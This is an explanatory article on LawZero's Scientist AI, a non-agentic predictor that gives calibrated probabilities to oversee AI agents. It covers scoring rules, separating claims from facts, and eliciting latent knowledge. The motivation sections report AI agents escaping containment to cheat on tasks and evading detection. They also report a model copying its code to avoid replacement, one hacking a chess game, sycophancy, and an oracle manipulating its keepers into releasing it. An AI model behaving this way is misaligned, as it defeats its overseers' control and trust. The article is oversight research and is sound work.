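# Non-agentic AI predictors: systems that answer with calibrated probabilities and oversee AI agents

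## What a non-agentic predictor is and why anyone would build one

A non-agentic AI predictor is a system that takes a question and some context and returns a probability. It pursues no goals of its own and has few ways to act. Its main proposed use is to oversee AI agents, which are systems that choose actions to bring about particular outcomes. Suppose a company lets an agent tidy up its servers, and the agent proposes a command that deletes a batch of old folders. Before the command runs, the predictor receives the command, a description of the servers, and the question "Would running this command cause serious data loss?" It answers with a probability of 4%, and doesn't refuse the command or suggest a better one. Ordinary code then compares the 4% with a limit that people at the company chose beforehand. The code would block the command if the limit were 1% and let it run if the limit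 were 10%.

Another AI agent could do this checking, but an agent may have a stake in the answer. If the command would further the checker's own goals, the checker has a reason to give a low number instead of a true one. The most developed design for a checker without such a stake is the Scientist AI of Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montréal in 2025. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call the design's central predictor "disinterested" because its answers depend on the data and the starting assumptions, not on the effects those answers would have in the world. It is still unknown whether anyone can train a capable system like this, and LawZero has not yet shown a complete one.

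### The three pillars of agency

In decision theory, a rational agent is anything that acts as though it had beliefs and preferences and picks its actions to suit them. Engineers who want to build something less agentic need a finer definition, because they can't tell from this one what to remove. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview of the design by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, therefore breaks agency into three pillars (affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence), each of which comes in degrees.

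Affordances are the actions a system can take. A scale can only display a weight. A language model with internet access has far more affordances, such as sending emails, querying databases and running code.

Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess engine has it, because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, has no preferred category if its training rewards it only for giving high probability to the correct one (its "log likelihood"). Fornasiere and colleagues note that it acquires a preference if its developers count errors on one category double. They also consider a language model that has only learned the statistics of human text not to be goal-directed, but add that developers can easily give it goals through further training or through the software they wrap around it.

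Intelligence covers learning, memory and drawing inferences from what one knows. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who can have plenty of intelligence but no affordances, or means of acting on the world.

The Scientist AI design limits a system's affordances (its room to act) and its goal-directedness, but not its intelligence. The predictor has few affordances because it can only output probabilities. Its choice of probabilities is also constrained, since the data and starting assumptions determine one correct probability for each question. A perfectly trained predictor therefore could not pick a different answer in order to influence someone. The training process limits goal-directedness because it never favours a predictor for what its answers would cause, a property called consequence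 invariance.

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues claim that a system must have all three pillars to pose the dangers that worry them, so removing any one would prevent most cases in which people lose control of an AI. They restrict two anyway, as engineers do with safety-critical parts, because agency is a matter of degree and a restriction may hold only partly. Their argument rests on definitions, and they acknowledge gaps in it. A trained network only approximates the one correct answer. And a user with goals can rebuild an agent out of a goalless predictor by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next, carrying out the answers and feeding back the results.

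### Goals that nobody specified

LawZero's reason for building a non-agentic predictor, rather than simply giving agents good goals, is that the usual training methods can give a system goals that nobody chose. In a September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio traces this to both stages of training.

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to imitate what people write. People write to persuade, sell, and win, so the model reproduces some of those aims along with the facts. Staying alive and keeping control of one's circumstances are common themes in human writing, so they are in the training data too.

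In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers adjust the model by trial and error so that behaviour that scores well becomes more likely. Part of this training rewards correct reasoning on problems with checkable answers, part rewards completing tasks with software tools, and part rewards responses that human raters approve of or that an AI stand-in for them scores highly. Approval is an imprecise measure of quality because raters respond to flattery and miss things they aren't shown. Text that tells people what they want to hear often scores better than text that is true, which leads to the sycophancy that most chatbot users have encountered. Reinforcement learning also introduces what researchers call instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining control over one's surroundings. These help with almost any other aim, so a system that searches well for ways to earn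 reward may arrive at them unprompted. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues call the combined result "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified and may not be able to detect from what the system writes.

Events in 2026 made the worry less hypothetical. Bengio recounts that AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection, and worked together on cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. The incidents he links to include the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

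He presents his explanation as a set of hypotheses, which is appropriate because the incidents don't show which of the possible causes was responsible. An agent rewarded for finishing tasks has a reason to cheat on a test whatever text it learned from, so a breakout during a test is weak evidence that imitation or training for raters' approval was the cause. Sycophancy is better evidence about approval, because the link between raters' scores and the behaviour is more direct. The case for a predictor doesn't depend much on which cause was responsible, since the design tries to remove all of them. It depends much more on whether a system can learn from human text without absorbing the goals in it.

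In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares the predictor to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one. The predictor should treat what people say as behaviour to explain, never as a pattern to continue. The analogy does not establish much, because psychologists bring their own values to the work, while a network starts with none and is shaped entirely by training.

### What the number means

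The 4% in the opening example rests on a handful of ideas from probability theory.

Before the predictor looks at the details of a command, it needs a starting estimate, the **prior**. Say that 1 in 100 of the commands this agent proposes would cause serious data loss; the prior is then 1%. Next the predictor reads the command and finds a wildcard, a symbol that makes a deletion apply to everything in a folder. Suppose 80% of damaging commands contain a wildcard and only 20% of harmless ones do. Out of 10,000 commands, 100 are damaging and 80 of those have the wildcard, while 9,900 are harmless and 1,980 of those have it. So among the 2,060 commands with a wildcard, 80 are damaging, which is 3.9%. This updated figure is the **posterior**. The Scientist AI applies the same operation on an enormous scale. It starts from a prior P₀ over statements about the world, conditions it on a dataset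 Dₙ of n examples, and gets

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

the probability of a statement y in a context x, given everything in the data. No computer can work this out exactly for questions of any interest, so the predictor learns to approximate it.

A posterior can be wrong, as the 4% would be if the figures for wildcards came from an unrepresentative set of servers. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest when only the prior, the data and the limits of the model shape its answers, and they say explicitly that an honest predictor can be mistaken.

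The **log-odds** of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 4% has about −3.2, and 96% has about +3.2. Log-odds let us update on evidence by addition. The prior of 1% is −4.6 in log-odds. A wildcard is four times as common among damaging commands as among harmless ones, so it adds ln 4, or 1.4. The sum is −3.2, the same 4% as before. More importantly for oversight, log-odds make large relative changes in small probabilities easy to see. Reducing the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.1% lowers it by less than one percentage point but makes disaster ten times rarer. In log-odds, this is a step of 2.3, as large as the step from 50% down to 9%. This makes log-odds a natural scale for a guardrail, the check that blocks an answer or action when its predicted harm is too high.

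A predictor is **calibrated** if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a calibrated predictor gives each of 1,000 commands a 4% chance of destroying data, and all of them run, about 40 should destroy data. Calibration alone is a weak requirement. If 1% of the commands this agent proposed would destroy data, a predictor that answered 1% every time would be perfectly calibrated but useless as an overseer, because it couldn't distinguish dangerous commands from safe ones.

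What training needs, then, is a score that rewards calibration and informative answers together. A **proper scoring rule** does this: it is a way of scoring forecasts under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually holds. The standard example is the log score. For a reported probability q and an outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

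S(q, y) = y ln q + (1 − y) ln(1 − q).

The score is always zero or negative, and higher is better. If a forecaster's real estimate is 4% and it reports 4%, its expected score is 0.04 × ln 0.04 + 0.96 × ln 0.96, or about −0.168. Reporting 1% lowers the expected score to −0.194, and reporting 20% lowers it to −0.279. Any other report also does worse than the true one, because the expected score for an estimate p and a report q is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is highest only when q = p.

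Many reasonable-looking scoring rules lack this property. For example, one rule gives a forecaster who reports probability q a score of q if the event happens and 1 − q if it doesn't. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes the probability is 4% does best by reporting 0%. Human approval isn't a proper scoring rule either, since a rater who likes confident answers will rate "this is safe" higher than "4%".

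The log score is also the log likelihood from the classifier example, so it can be used to measure the preference that double weight creates. If the developers count the "data loss" cases twice, the best report for a true probability p becomes 2p / (1 + p), so a true 4% is reported as about 7.7%, even though the evidence is the same. A safety engineer might welcome an error in that direction, but anyone who reads the 7.7% as a probability will be misled.

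All of this assumes that the forecast does not change the event it is about. If it can, a forecaster may be able to raise its score by making the world more predictable, and truthful reporting is no longer guaranteed.

### From the boxed oracle to LawZero

The idea of a machine that only answers questions is older than today's language models. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the Oracle AI, an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. They considered various methods of controlling one and found difficulties even in this narrow case. They concluded that an oracle might in general be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous.

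The main difficulty is that answers are also actions, because people read them and act on them. A superintelligent oracle with its own goals might persuade its keepers to release it, through bribery, blackmail or a show of benevolence, or it might give answers whose side effects lead to its release without anyone noticing. Perfectly isolating the computer would not prevent either. In terms of the pillars, the boxed oracle has few affordances but keeps its intelligence and possibly its goals, and with enough intelligence it may be able to do a lot with a small affordance.

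Bengio and his co-authors keep the oracle's restricted output but focus on training rather than containment. According to the 2026 paper, earlier work tried to contain a fully formed superintelligence, whereas the Scientist AI is meant to be contained while it develops, under a training process that makes it very unlikely to form preferences. If the training works, the system will not want to escape, but if it fails, safety again depends on containment alone.

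The design first appeared at length in the 2025 paper, which uses no equations. In it, Bengio and colleagues describe a world model that generates theories to explain the data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They name three uses: helping scientists, guarding against unsafe agents, and assisting research on how to build more capable AI safely. The quick way to build the system is to adapt an existing frontier model into a guardrail. The slower way is to train a predictor from scratch, which they expect to give much stronger guarantees because the predictor would never have been trained by human imitation or reinforcement learning. LawZero published the mathematics in mid-2026 in *Safety from Honesty* and announced it in a release titled *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

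Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025, and Mila, Québec's AI institute, incubated it. In his launch post, Bengio cited experiments in which models had shown worrying behaviour. One model learned that a new version would replace it and covertly copied its code into the system where that version would run. Another, facing defeat at chess, hacked the computer to win.

Reports give different figures for LawZero's initial funding. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports $30 million. LawZero gave the same figure, in US dollars, in The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*, and said that a Gates Foundation grant and other gifts had since brought the total above US$35 million. A later article, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, cites $40 million from philanthropic backers but doesn't specify the currency.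 This is probably the same initial sum in Canadian dollars, since Be Giant is a Canadian publication and US$30 million was worth roughly C$41 million in June 2025.

Governments have since promised far more. In February 2026 Canada and Germany signed a joint declaration on AI that named LawZero's kind of work as a possible area of cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). On 16 September LawZero (2026) announced that the two countries would give it up to C$300 million for researchers, an office in Berlin and its own computing infrastructure in Canada. The Polish broadcaster TVN24 reported that C$150 million would come from Canada and €100 million from Germany, which together slightly exceed the announced ceiling (*Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*).

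Whether the design works depends partly on funding. At the launch, Bengio said that a guardrail AI must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, as TRT World reported, and that he aimed to demonstrate the method so that donors, governments or AI labs would pay to train it at the scale of the leading models. LawZero does not plan to show its first working products until 2027, according to Be Giant, and the 2026 paper lists requirements for rewriting the training data but does not give a finished algorithm.

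### The pipeline in outline

The command from the opening example shows how the parts fit together in the version that Bengio and colleagues set out in 2026. Software first rewrites the training data so that each text records who claimed what, a step called contextualization. A forum post that calls the command safe becomes the statement that a certain user called it safe on a certain date, which leaves open whether it is safe. Training then fits the predictor, a neural network, to this fixed dataset, so that for a context x and a statement y it returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the posterior probability. The network can answer directly, or an explainer can first propose latent statements, whose truth nobody has observed, such as "a recent backup of these folders exists". The predictor estimates the probability of these as well, and the system averages over them. If the backup gets 90%, and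 data loss gets 0.5% with a backup and 35% without one, the answer is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 35%, again about 4%, and people at the company can check the reason for it. Ordinary, inspectable code called the scaffold then decides what leaves the system. It uses the same predictor as a guardrail, to estimate how much likelier a specified harm becomes if the answer goes out or the command runs than if the system abstains. If that difference, measured in log-odds, passes a threshold, the scaffold withholds the answer or blocks the command.

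## Teaching a predictor the difference between a claim and a fact

Before any training, contextualization marks each record as either a fact or someone's claim. Fornasiere and colleagues give two reasons for this step. The first is that a model may pick up writers' aims along with their facts. The second is that much of what people write is false or unverified, and a model that treats it as true learns to repeat confident errors. Both problems come from treating text as a description of the world rather than a record of what people chose to say about it.

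Even when a statement is false, it is true that a particular source made it at a particular time. For example, the Sun doesn't revolve around the Earth, but Ptolemy wrote that it does. If the training data record that Ptolemy wrote this, the record is true, and the predictor can learn from it without accepting his claim.

### Which records count as facts

Bengio and colleagues allow only two kinds of record. A factual observation is a directly measured value, the output of a program that someone ran, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said something, with the venue and date. Only factual observations use "factual syntax", a format that marks the statement itself as true. In the opening example, a log entry showing that a program opened a folder on the company's servers on Tuesday would be a factual observation. An engineer's message that nobody needs the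 folder would be a communication act, even if the engineer is right.

Bengio and colleagues give an example from the Flat Earth Society's FAQ, which includes the claim "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²". The contextualized record is that this claim appeared in the FAQ in 2025. Whether the Earth really accelerates upward becomes a latent variable for the predictor to infer. They expect the predictor to give the claim a negligible probability because it conflicts with most of the other data.

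Text that makes no claim, such as "Hello!", is also recorded as something a person said, because "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" can be true or false. The predictor can use such records to learn when people greet each other, without learning to greet anyone itself.

By default, the software labels anything that isn't clearly a measurement, a computation or a proof as a communication act. In a 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio put even the claims in scientific papers in this category, alongside tweets. The default makes sense because mistaking a claim for a fact does much more harm than the reverse. When the software files a true measurement as a claim, the predictor loses some certainty, which it can regain from other evidence. But no later evidence can correct a false claim filed as a fact, because Bayesian updating gives probability 1 to everything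 in the dataset Dₙ.

The definitions don't settle when a well-supported inference is secure enough to count as a fact. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, although astronomers infer the orbit from measurements. Elsewhere in the same paper they treat scientific theories as communication acts, so that the predictor can compare rival theories without accepting the current consensus. The paper gives requirements for contextualization but no finished algorithm, so the people who design the software have to decide which inferences qualify as facts.

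Bengio and colleagues expect occasional errors in the rewriting, and propose handling them with data-quality checks and more frequent abstention. Bengio also pointed out in the talk that the developers must make sure that text attributed to a web page really came from that page. Otherwise an attacker could forge the source and date, and the record of the claim would itself be false.

### Inferring whether a claim is true

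Training an overseer on a dataset made up mostly of claims creates a problem. The company wants to know whether a command would destroy data, but a predictor trained only to predict records might instead become very good at guessing what an engineer would say about the command.

Bengio and colleagues require the explainer (the component that proposes latent statements) to include "X is true" among the possible causes whenever a record shows that someone claimed X. The explainer can also propose other causes, such as the source's wish to sell something. The predictor then has to put a probability on X to predict the record.

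Suppose X is "another program still uses these folders", with a prior of 10%. An engineer asserts X with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. Before hearing from the engineer, the predictor should assign the assertion a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 26%. If the engineer asserts X, the probability that X is true rises to 0.08 / 0.26, or 31%.

Odds make it easier to add sources. The prior odds are 1 to 9, and each independent assertion multiplies them by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Assertions from three independent engineers multiply them by 64, which gives odds of 64 to 9, or 88%. Three copies of one engineer's message multiply the odds by 4 only once, because after the message was sent, it would have been copied whether or not X was true.

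| Evidence for X | Odds | Probability of X | Chance that a new independent source asserts X |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% | 26% |
| One source | 4 to 9 | 31% | 38% |
| Three copies of one source | 4 to 9 | 31% | 38% |
| Three independent sources | 64 to 9 | 88% | 73% |

This is why the records need sources and dates. Without them, a predictor can't distinguish three copies of one claim from three independent reports. Even good metadata can miss a shared source, for example if all three engineers relied on the same outdated wiki page.

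The table's last column shows how the predictor can learn about X when nobody has labelled X as true or false. Suppose the dataset also contains an assertion from a fourth independent engineer. A predictor that still gave X a probability of 10% would assign this record a probability of 26%, for a log score of −1.35, while one that had moved to 88% would assign it 73%, for a better score of −0.32. Training favours the better score, so it pushes the estimate of X in the right direction. This happens in every field where people make claims, including fields with no factual records.

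However, the claims alone can't determine what X means. A second predictor could start X at 90% and assume that engineers assert X with probability 0.2 if it is true and 0.8 if it is false. Like the original predictor, it would give the first assertion a probability of 26% (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), and the two would match on every later assertion. Yet after three assertions, the second predictor would put X at 12% instead of 88%. It has, in effect, swapped true and false and treats the engineers as habitual liars. Further assertions about X would never make it score worse than the original, because both predict them equally well.

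Other data have to rule this predictor out. An access log might show a program reading the folders, or the records as a whole might show that engineers are right more often than wrong. Bengio and colleagues call this **semantic anchoring**. A factual statement gets its meaning from everything it must be consistent with, including paraphrases, translations, measurements, and the claims of people in different fields and periods. The same words name both the content of the claim and the latent fact. Learning one shared meaning for them compresses the data most, because a hidden second meaning would take extra description.

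### Eliciting latent knowledge

A predictor could complete all of this training and still answer "is X true?" with what a human would say. Researchers call the general problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates it with the SmartVault, a building where an AI operates the security machinery to protect a diamond.

The AI contains a model that predicts what the camera will show after any series of actions, and it carries out the plans whose predicted footage looks best to people. Some plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine. But to predict that footage correctly, the model must somehow represent the tampering, and the developers want to extract that information.

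Developers could add a second output, a "reporter", that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can only train it on scenes simple enough for people to know the answer. Training could produce a direct translator, which converts the model's internal picture of the room into human terms, or a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the footage. Both give the same answers on every correctly labeled training scene, so training doesn't clearly favor the translator. Their answers differ only when a plan is good enough to fool people, which is when the owner of the diamond needs the truth. If people mislabel even a few training scenes, the human simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes.

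The Scientist AI could come to treat "X is true" as meaning "people would say X". The design partly addresses this by keeping separate formats for the two. In his talk, Bengio explained that a question about what someone would write gets roughly the answer an ordinary language model gives, whereas a question in factual syntax is about the world.

The separation has some effect because the factual records contain measurements and proofs instead of human judgments. A human simulator would get the factual record wrong wherever people confidently claimed one thing and instruments measured another, and training would penalise it. The SmartVault's reporter lacks this protection because human judgments are its only labels. But the protection covers only what is measured, and nobody can directly measure a person's intentions, for instance, which Bengio and colleagues class as unobservable.

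The explainer also helps somewhat, because it has to state in ordinary language which latent facts an answer relies on, and the predictor uses its probabilities for those facts to produce the answer. An explanation that doesn't support its conclusion should therefore create inconsistencies, which the training objective penalises.

Bengio also argues that safety doesn't require a full solution to ELK. He treats the predictor as a classifier that answers "true" if it assigns a statement a probability close to 1, "false" if the probability is close to 0, and "unknown" otherwise. It trains only on statements whose truth is certain. With enough data and computing power, he argues, its confident answers will be correct, and the worst remaining failure is answering "unknown" when it could have worked out the answer. An overseer can tolerate this failure by blocking any action whose safety is unknown.

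Future harm doesn't fit this scheme directly, because whether a command will destroy data is uncertain today. Bengio proposes asking about the probability instead. "The probability of data loss, given all the data, is below 1%" is a mathematical statement about the posterior, so it is already true or false, and a predictor with enough computing power could determine which.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because it describes a limit that no real system reaches, and because a human simulator would also answer "true" with great confidence when tampered footage fooled people. To trust confident answers, we therefore need a separate reason to think that training won't produce a human simulator. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues assume that the predictor's answers approach the posterior on nearly all the questions it will face, and prove from this that unjustified confidence becomes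 rare. ELK is largely the question of what justifies that assumption where people can't check the answers.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully solved ELK. A network may contain information that no natural-language statement expresses, and that information could influence its answers without appearing in any explanation. They rely on a separate safety argument to address the possibility that this hidden information includes goals.

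### Two premises left to experiment

Much of the reply to ELK depends on two premises that Bengio and colleagues support with informal arguments and leave to experiment.

One premise is that factual explanations will dominate because they compress the data. People usually make claims because of facts about the world. A single fact, such as a chemical compound having a certain property, can explain lab reports, product sheets and complaints in many languages, whereas a theory built only from claims needs a separate explanation for each. Facts also constrain one another, while accurate records of what two people said can contain contradictory claims.

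These arguments are convincing where what sources claim depends on what is true. But if a source asserts X with probability 0.8 whether or not X is true, each assertion multiplies the odds of X by 1, and even a thousand independent assertions leave X at its initial 10%. For propaganda, this is the right result. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with text claiming that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model would learn to repeat the claim, whereas the Scientist AI should learn more about the people who make it. However, in a field where most claims are made regardless of their truth, knowing whether X is true does little to help predict the records, so training gives the predictor little guidance about X.

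The other premise is that factual syntax keeps its meaning in fields where nearly all the data are claims, such as political history. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to learn this syntax where measurements are plentiful and apply it in those fields, because new statements combine familiar parts. They add that a wrong meaning may fit some records but generally won't fit all the related evidence.

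"Generally" is an important qualifier here. Semantic anchoring works well against bizarre meanings, but "experts agree that X" isn't bizarre. It is short, survives paraphrase and translation, and matches the truth wherever the experts are right. In a field without measurements, it could fit the records about as well as the truth does.

When an audience member asked Bengio which part of the programme might prove hardest, he said that the meanings of latent variables might drift during training. He had arguments against this but couldn't rule it out, and he suggested comparing the meanings with those of a normal language model. That would catch bizarre meanings, but it wouldn't reliably catch a variable that had shifted from representing what is true to representing what people agree on, because a normal language model also learned from what people say.

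Bengio and colleagues propose that anyone who builds a concrete system should read samples of the explainer's statements and run several kinds of test on the predictor's answers:

- Paraphrases and translations of a statement should get nearly the same probability. "Another program still uses these folders" and "some other program still depends on these folders" should not get 20% and 60%.
- Contradictory and implied statements should fit together. The probabilities of X and "X is false" should add up to 100%, and if X implies Y, then Y should be at least as likely as X.
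- A factual statement and the matching claim should get different answers when the evidence calls for it. It may be almost certain that an engineer said X and still doubtful that X is true.
- Factual questions should still work in fields where the training data consisted mostly of claims.

A predictor that had learned to predict expert consensus instead of truth could pass the paraphrase and contradiction tests, because consensus is mostly consistent. It could also pass the claim-versus-fact test if the claim came from one unreliable engineer. A harder version of the test on new fields would train the predictor on a field's claims but not its measurements, then score it on the cases where the claims turned out to be wrong.

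### How existing language models treat claims

Experiments on ordinary language models give some idea of how hard these tests might be. These models did not train on contextualized data, so the results can't show whether the design works.

Current models already distinguish claims from facts in prompts to some extent. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a situation and a hypothesis about it, then added one sentence that should make the hypothesis more or less likely. The sentence began either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Across 15 combinations of model and setup, new information moved the models' probabilities in the right direction by an average of 16 to 29 points. The hearsay wording reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15. This agrees with Bayes' rule, under which a claim from an imperfect source should count for less than the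 fact itself. However, in several setups hearsay also made probabilities move the wrong way more often. That shouldn't happen if the source is even slightly more likely to assert something true than something false. The dataset gives only the correct direction of each change, so it can't show whether the models discounted hearsay by the right amount.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models also adopt a source's answer more often as its stated past accuracy rises. The size of this effect varies between models. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), Google's Gemma adopted a source's wrong answer 1.3% of the time when the prompt described the source as 20% reliable, and 58.6% of the time at 90%. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 changed comparatively little.

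Models handle repetition less well. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) showed 13 open-weight models conflicting tables about fictional people and organisations, and asked which value was correct. The models normally favoured a government source over a social media user. When the same user's table appeared twice, all 13 switched to the user, with an average shift of 30 points. Two different users with a table each produced a shift of 34 points, but naming both users above a single table produced a shift of only 6. So the models were responding mostly to how often the text appeared, when they should have been responding to the number of sources. In the worked example, the same mistake would give three copies nearly as much weight as three witnesses. Telling the models to ignore repetition usually didn't fix the problem. Fine-tuning one small model and adding a prompt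 about credibility reduced the effect by up to 79%.

These experiments all put the claims in a prompt. Contextualization has to work during training, where ordinary methods do much worse. Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, fine-tuned the model Qwen3-8B on documents containing invented claims, such as the singer Ed Sheeran winning Olympic gold in the 100 metres. Notices before and after each document stated that its contents were untrue. The trained models still identified the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time, although models easily understand such notices in a prompt. Penman suggests that the notices may have too little influence because they make up a small part of the text. Adding a module that edits the training updates raised the figure to about 91%.

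The apparent quality of a source may not help much either. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers rewrote synthetic training documents to cite well-known institutions, to cite invented ones, or to remove every sign of credibility. These changes did not strongly affect what the models learned. Consistency between the documents and direct repetition of the false claim mattered more.

Unlike these models, the Scientist AI gives each claim its own truth variable instead of attaching a notice to text that the model learns word by word. It would also start from a new network, though Bengio and colleagues would accept experiments on adapted language models as evidence. These differences could matter, because the fine-tuning results suggest that labels alone will not be enough. If contextualization works, it will probably be because the truth variables make the predictor use the labels.

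### Contested and moral claims

Some statements may have no truth value for the predictor to infer. Philosophers disagree about whether "torture is wrong" can be true or false, and non-cognitivists hold that it can't. One could object that contextualizing the sentence requires first taking a side in this dispute.

Bengio and colleagues say a predictor can record the sentence "torture is wrong" as "Agent A said 'torture is wrong'". People who disagree about morality can still agree that this record is either true or false. The predictor would also record who said "red is the best color", because that sentence expresses a preference, though it looks like a claim about the world.

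The reply solves the problem for the record but only postpones it for the latent variable. The rule about explanations requires "X is true" as a possible cause whenever someone claims X. For "torture is wrong", the software must either create such a variable, which assumes the sentence can be true, or leave it out, which assumes it can't. Treating "Red is the best color" as only a preference is a small judgment of this kind, and harder cases will be more controversial.

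Bengio and colleagues' argument for accuracy covers only statements with determinate truth values. Even if moral claims have such values, they don't guarantee that the predictor would converge on the moral truth. People can often avoid this problem by choosing the overseer's questions carefully. For example, they can ask "Would this command delete files that have no backup?", which has a definite answer, instead of "Would it be wrong to run this command?", which may not. Bengio said in his talk that people should decide where the red lines are, preferably through a democratic process, and the predictor would then estimate how likely an action is to cross them.

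## Training towards the probabilities the evidence supports

Once contextualization has separated claims from facts, training must teach the predictor to estimate probabilities from the records. For each question y in a context x, the predictor's answer Q(y | x) should approach the posterior Pₙ(y | x), the result of updating the prior P₀ on the dataset Dₙ.

Bengio and colleagues put the prior on causal models, which are programs that specify what causes what, and suggest a prior that favours shorter programs. If exactly one causal model W is correct, the exact answer is a weighted average of what all the models predict:

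Pₙ(y | x) = Σ w(W) P(y | x, Dₙ, W) / Σ w(W), where w(W) = P₀(W) P(x, Dₙ | W).

Each weight w(W) combines how plausible the model was at the start with how well it predicts the records. Working out one weight may be easy, but there are far too many models to add up all their weights. Five variables can be linked by cause and effect, without loops, in 29,281 ways, and ten variables in about 4 × 10¹⁸. The Scientist AI has a variable for every statement its language can express, so the predictor has to approximate the sum.

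### An objective with one minimum

Training works by reducing a number called the objective or loss. Bengio and colleagues require an objective J that is zero when the predictor matches the posterior on every question and positive for any other predictor, so the posterior is the only minimum. If two predictors could tie for the best score, something other than the evidence would decide which one training produced.

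The log score, a proper scoring rule, has this property for questions whose outcomes appear in the data. The same property is harder to get for latent statements, whose truth nobody observes. Bengio and colleagues state what J must do but do not give a concrete objective or an algorithm for minimising it.

Even when there is a single minimum, every real predictor will only come close to it, so its answers can still differ somewhat from those at the minimum. The table shows how large the difference could be if J were the log score and the expected loss on a question were at most 0.001 above the minimum.

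| Posterior | Lowest answer allowed | Highest answer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | 32% | 36% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.016% | 0.31% |

When an event is rare, a predictor can make a much larger relative error for the same small extra loss. This is a problem for oversight, which will mostly involve estimating the risk of rare disasters. A predictor could report a 0.1% risk as a sixth of its true value and incur almost no extra loss.

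J is an average over many training questions, which makes this worse. If safety questions carry 1% of the weight, an average excess loss of 0.001 could mean an excess of 0.1 on those questions. Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to give safety questions a minimum share of the weight, but leave the size of that share to the designers.

### Checking an answer against its reasons

Bengio and colleagues call the predictor's direct answer "system 1", after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking. They call the average over the explainer's latent statements "system 2". Training penalises any difference between the two numbers.

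Let y be "this command will destroy data" and z be "another program still uses these folders". The explainer proposes z, and the predictor gives three probabilities:

- Q(z) = 0.3
- Q(y | z) = 0.9
- Q(y | not z) = 0.1

Together these imply a probability for y:

Q(y) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34.

If the predictor's direct answer is 0.6, at least one of the four numbers must be wrong. Training could make them consistent by lowering the direct answer to 0.34, raising Q(z) to 0.625, or raising Q(y | not z) to about 0.47.

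Consistency alone isn't enough to choose between these repairs, because a predictor that ignored all the data and always answered from its prior would be perfectly consistent. The choice has to depend on the records, such as access logs that make z more or less likely. The objective must therefore both reward fitting the data and penalise inconsistency.

*Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph* (Richardson, 2022) offers a way to treat these as one task. The method is to collect all the beliefs and observations and find the joint probability distribution that comes closest to satisfying them. The remaining mismatch is the loss. In the example, with equal weight on every belief, the closest distribution gives y a probability of about 0.47 and leaves a mismatch of 0.07. If the direct answer were 0.34, the mismatch would be zero.

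The log score is a special case of this measure of mismatch. If the predictor gives y a probability of q and a record then shows that y happened, the mismatch between the belief and the record is −ln q, which is the penalty under the log score. So the same measure can cover a prediction's conflicts with records and with the predictor's other beliefs.

Bengio and colleagues cite this work as the basis for training by removing inconsistencies. It explains what training should reduce, but the reduction still takes a lot of compute. A joint distribution over 300 true-or-false statements covers 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so training can check only a tiny sample of the possible conflicts.

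The system also needs sampling to answer questions. The explainer proposes several small sets of statements, the predictor draws truth values for them according to its own probabilities, and the system averages the resulting answers, a method called Monte Carlo averaging. In the example, the predictor would draw "z is true" about 30% of the time, and the answer would be 0.9 for those draws and 0.1 for the rest. With 100 draws, the average would typically land within about 0.04 of 0.34.

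That precision is fine for a 34% risk but may be useless for a rare one. If a fault has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and would certainly cause a disaster, 100 draws would miss it about 90% of the time. An overseer would do better to calculate the fault's contribution directly, as in the sum for z, but it can do this only if the explainer proposes the fault.

### Learning which explanations to propose

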